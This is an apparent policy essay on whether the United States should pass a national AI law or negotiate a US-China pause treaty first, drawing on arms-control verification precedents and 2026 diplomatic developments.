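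The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections under their 1987 missile treaty even though they deeply distrusted each other. American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a Soviet missile factory, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. By contrast, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing it. AI needs large facilities, as missiles do, but its equipment has many peaceful uses, like the equipment used in biology.

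It would also be difficult to punish China or the United States for a violation. Sanctions might deter a small country, but attacking a nuclear power's data centre could start a war. The realistic response to a nuclear power's violation would be for the other side to leave the treaty and resume development. Verification therefore has to detect a violation early enough for the other side to catch up, though it doesn't have to be perfect.

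### Where governments stand

In his UN speech of 22 September, Trump also rejected international efforts to regulate AI and compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which he calls a hoax. Sam Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council the next day. Altman asked for shared ways of measuring AI's abilities and risks, and for secure channels through which governments could report threats. Amodei suggested starting with agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Neither proposal would pause development, but countries would need shared measurements to agree on a pause. Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI.

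On 24 September, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue. Two days later, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. Bessent expected it to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). The governments had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, but public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would follow a warning, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

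Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA found no mention of this in the written statements. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control." Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

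The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails," saying that superintelligence "may be too super." KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. The announcement is a real change from his September speech, but so far commits neither country to any limits. Days before the summit, Washington had tightened its chip restrictions, and China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

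The G20 has so far favoured less regulation. In early September, its members endorsed the Carolina Principles, an American proposal that discourages new regulators for AI and favours using existing authorities. AI Central, a newsletter, reports that China and Russia agreed. The principles aren't binding, and they allow new rules for "truly novel circumstances," which could easily include AI that escapes its developer's control. Still, Sanders's proposed department would be the kind of new regulator they discourage.

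Britain takes over the G20 presidency in Miami. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to agree an AI safety pact at the Manchester summit in November 2027, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico report. Few people know what the pact would contain, and it would need American and Chinese support. Some of the American bills could be law before the summit if Congress moved as fast as California did.

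### Law first or agreement first?

David Kyler, who runs an environmental group in Georgia, supports a treaty to halt AI's advancement until effective controls exist. *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort* (Kyler, 2026) argues that the public cannot be protected without an international agreement. That goes too far, since an American law could have covered the break-ins of 2026, which American companies caused. But he is right that no national law can protect Americans from a dangerous model trained elsewhere.

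A national charter would make a joint pause easier to negotiate. If American companies had to register large groups of chips and report big training runs, the president could show China what those companies were doing, and a suspension power would let him enforce the terms at home. The government would also learn whether verification works. If inspectors with full legal access to an American data centre couldn't tell training from ordinary use, they would have little hope of doing so in China.

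A treaty doesn't create these powers by itself. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the law implementing it until October 1998, and international inspectors first visited American chemical companies in 2000. A similar delay would be very harmful with AI. Approving a treaty also takes two-thirds of the Senate, or 67 votes if all senators are present, compared with the 60 that a bill usually needs.

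National rules can also give companies a reason to want a treaty. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing ozone-destroying chemicals in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol limited those chemicals internationally. American producers later supported international limits, partly because they wanted foreign competitors to face the same rules.

The argument for agreeing on a pause first is that it would answer the competition objection. In the worked example, a state that expects its rival to pause will itself pause at a threshold of 1.59 instead of 8.86. Many legislators who would never vote for a lone pause might vote for a joint one, and for the law needed to carry it out. But China would have to trust a promise that the president could not yet enforce at home.

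Congress could get much of this benefit without waiting for an agreement. A charter could start inspections and reporting immediately, and authorise a pause that would begin only once inspectors had confirmed that China had stopped comparable work. American companies would lose little of their lead if China refused, and if it accepted, the United States could pause without first taking a year or more to pass a law.
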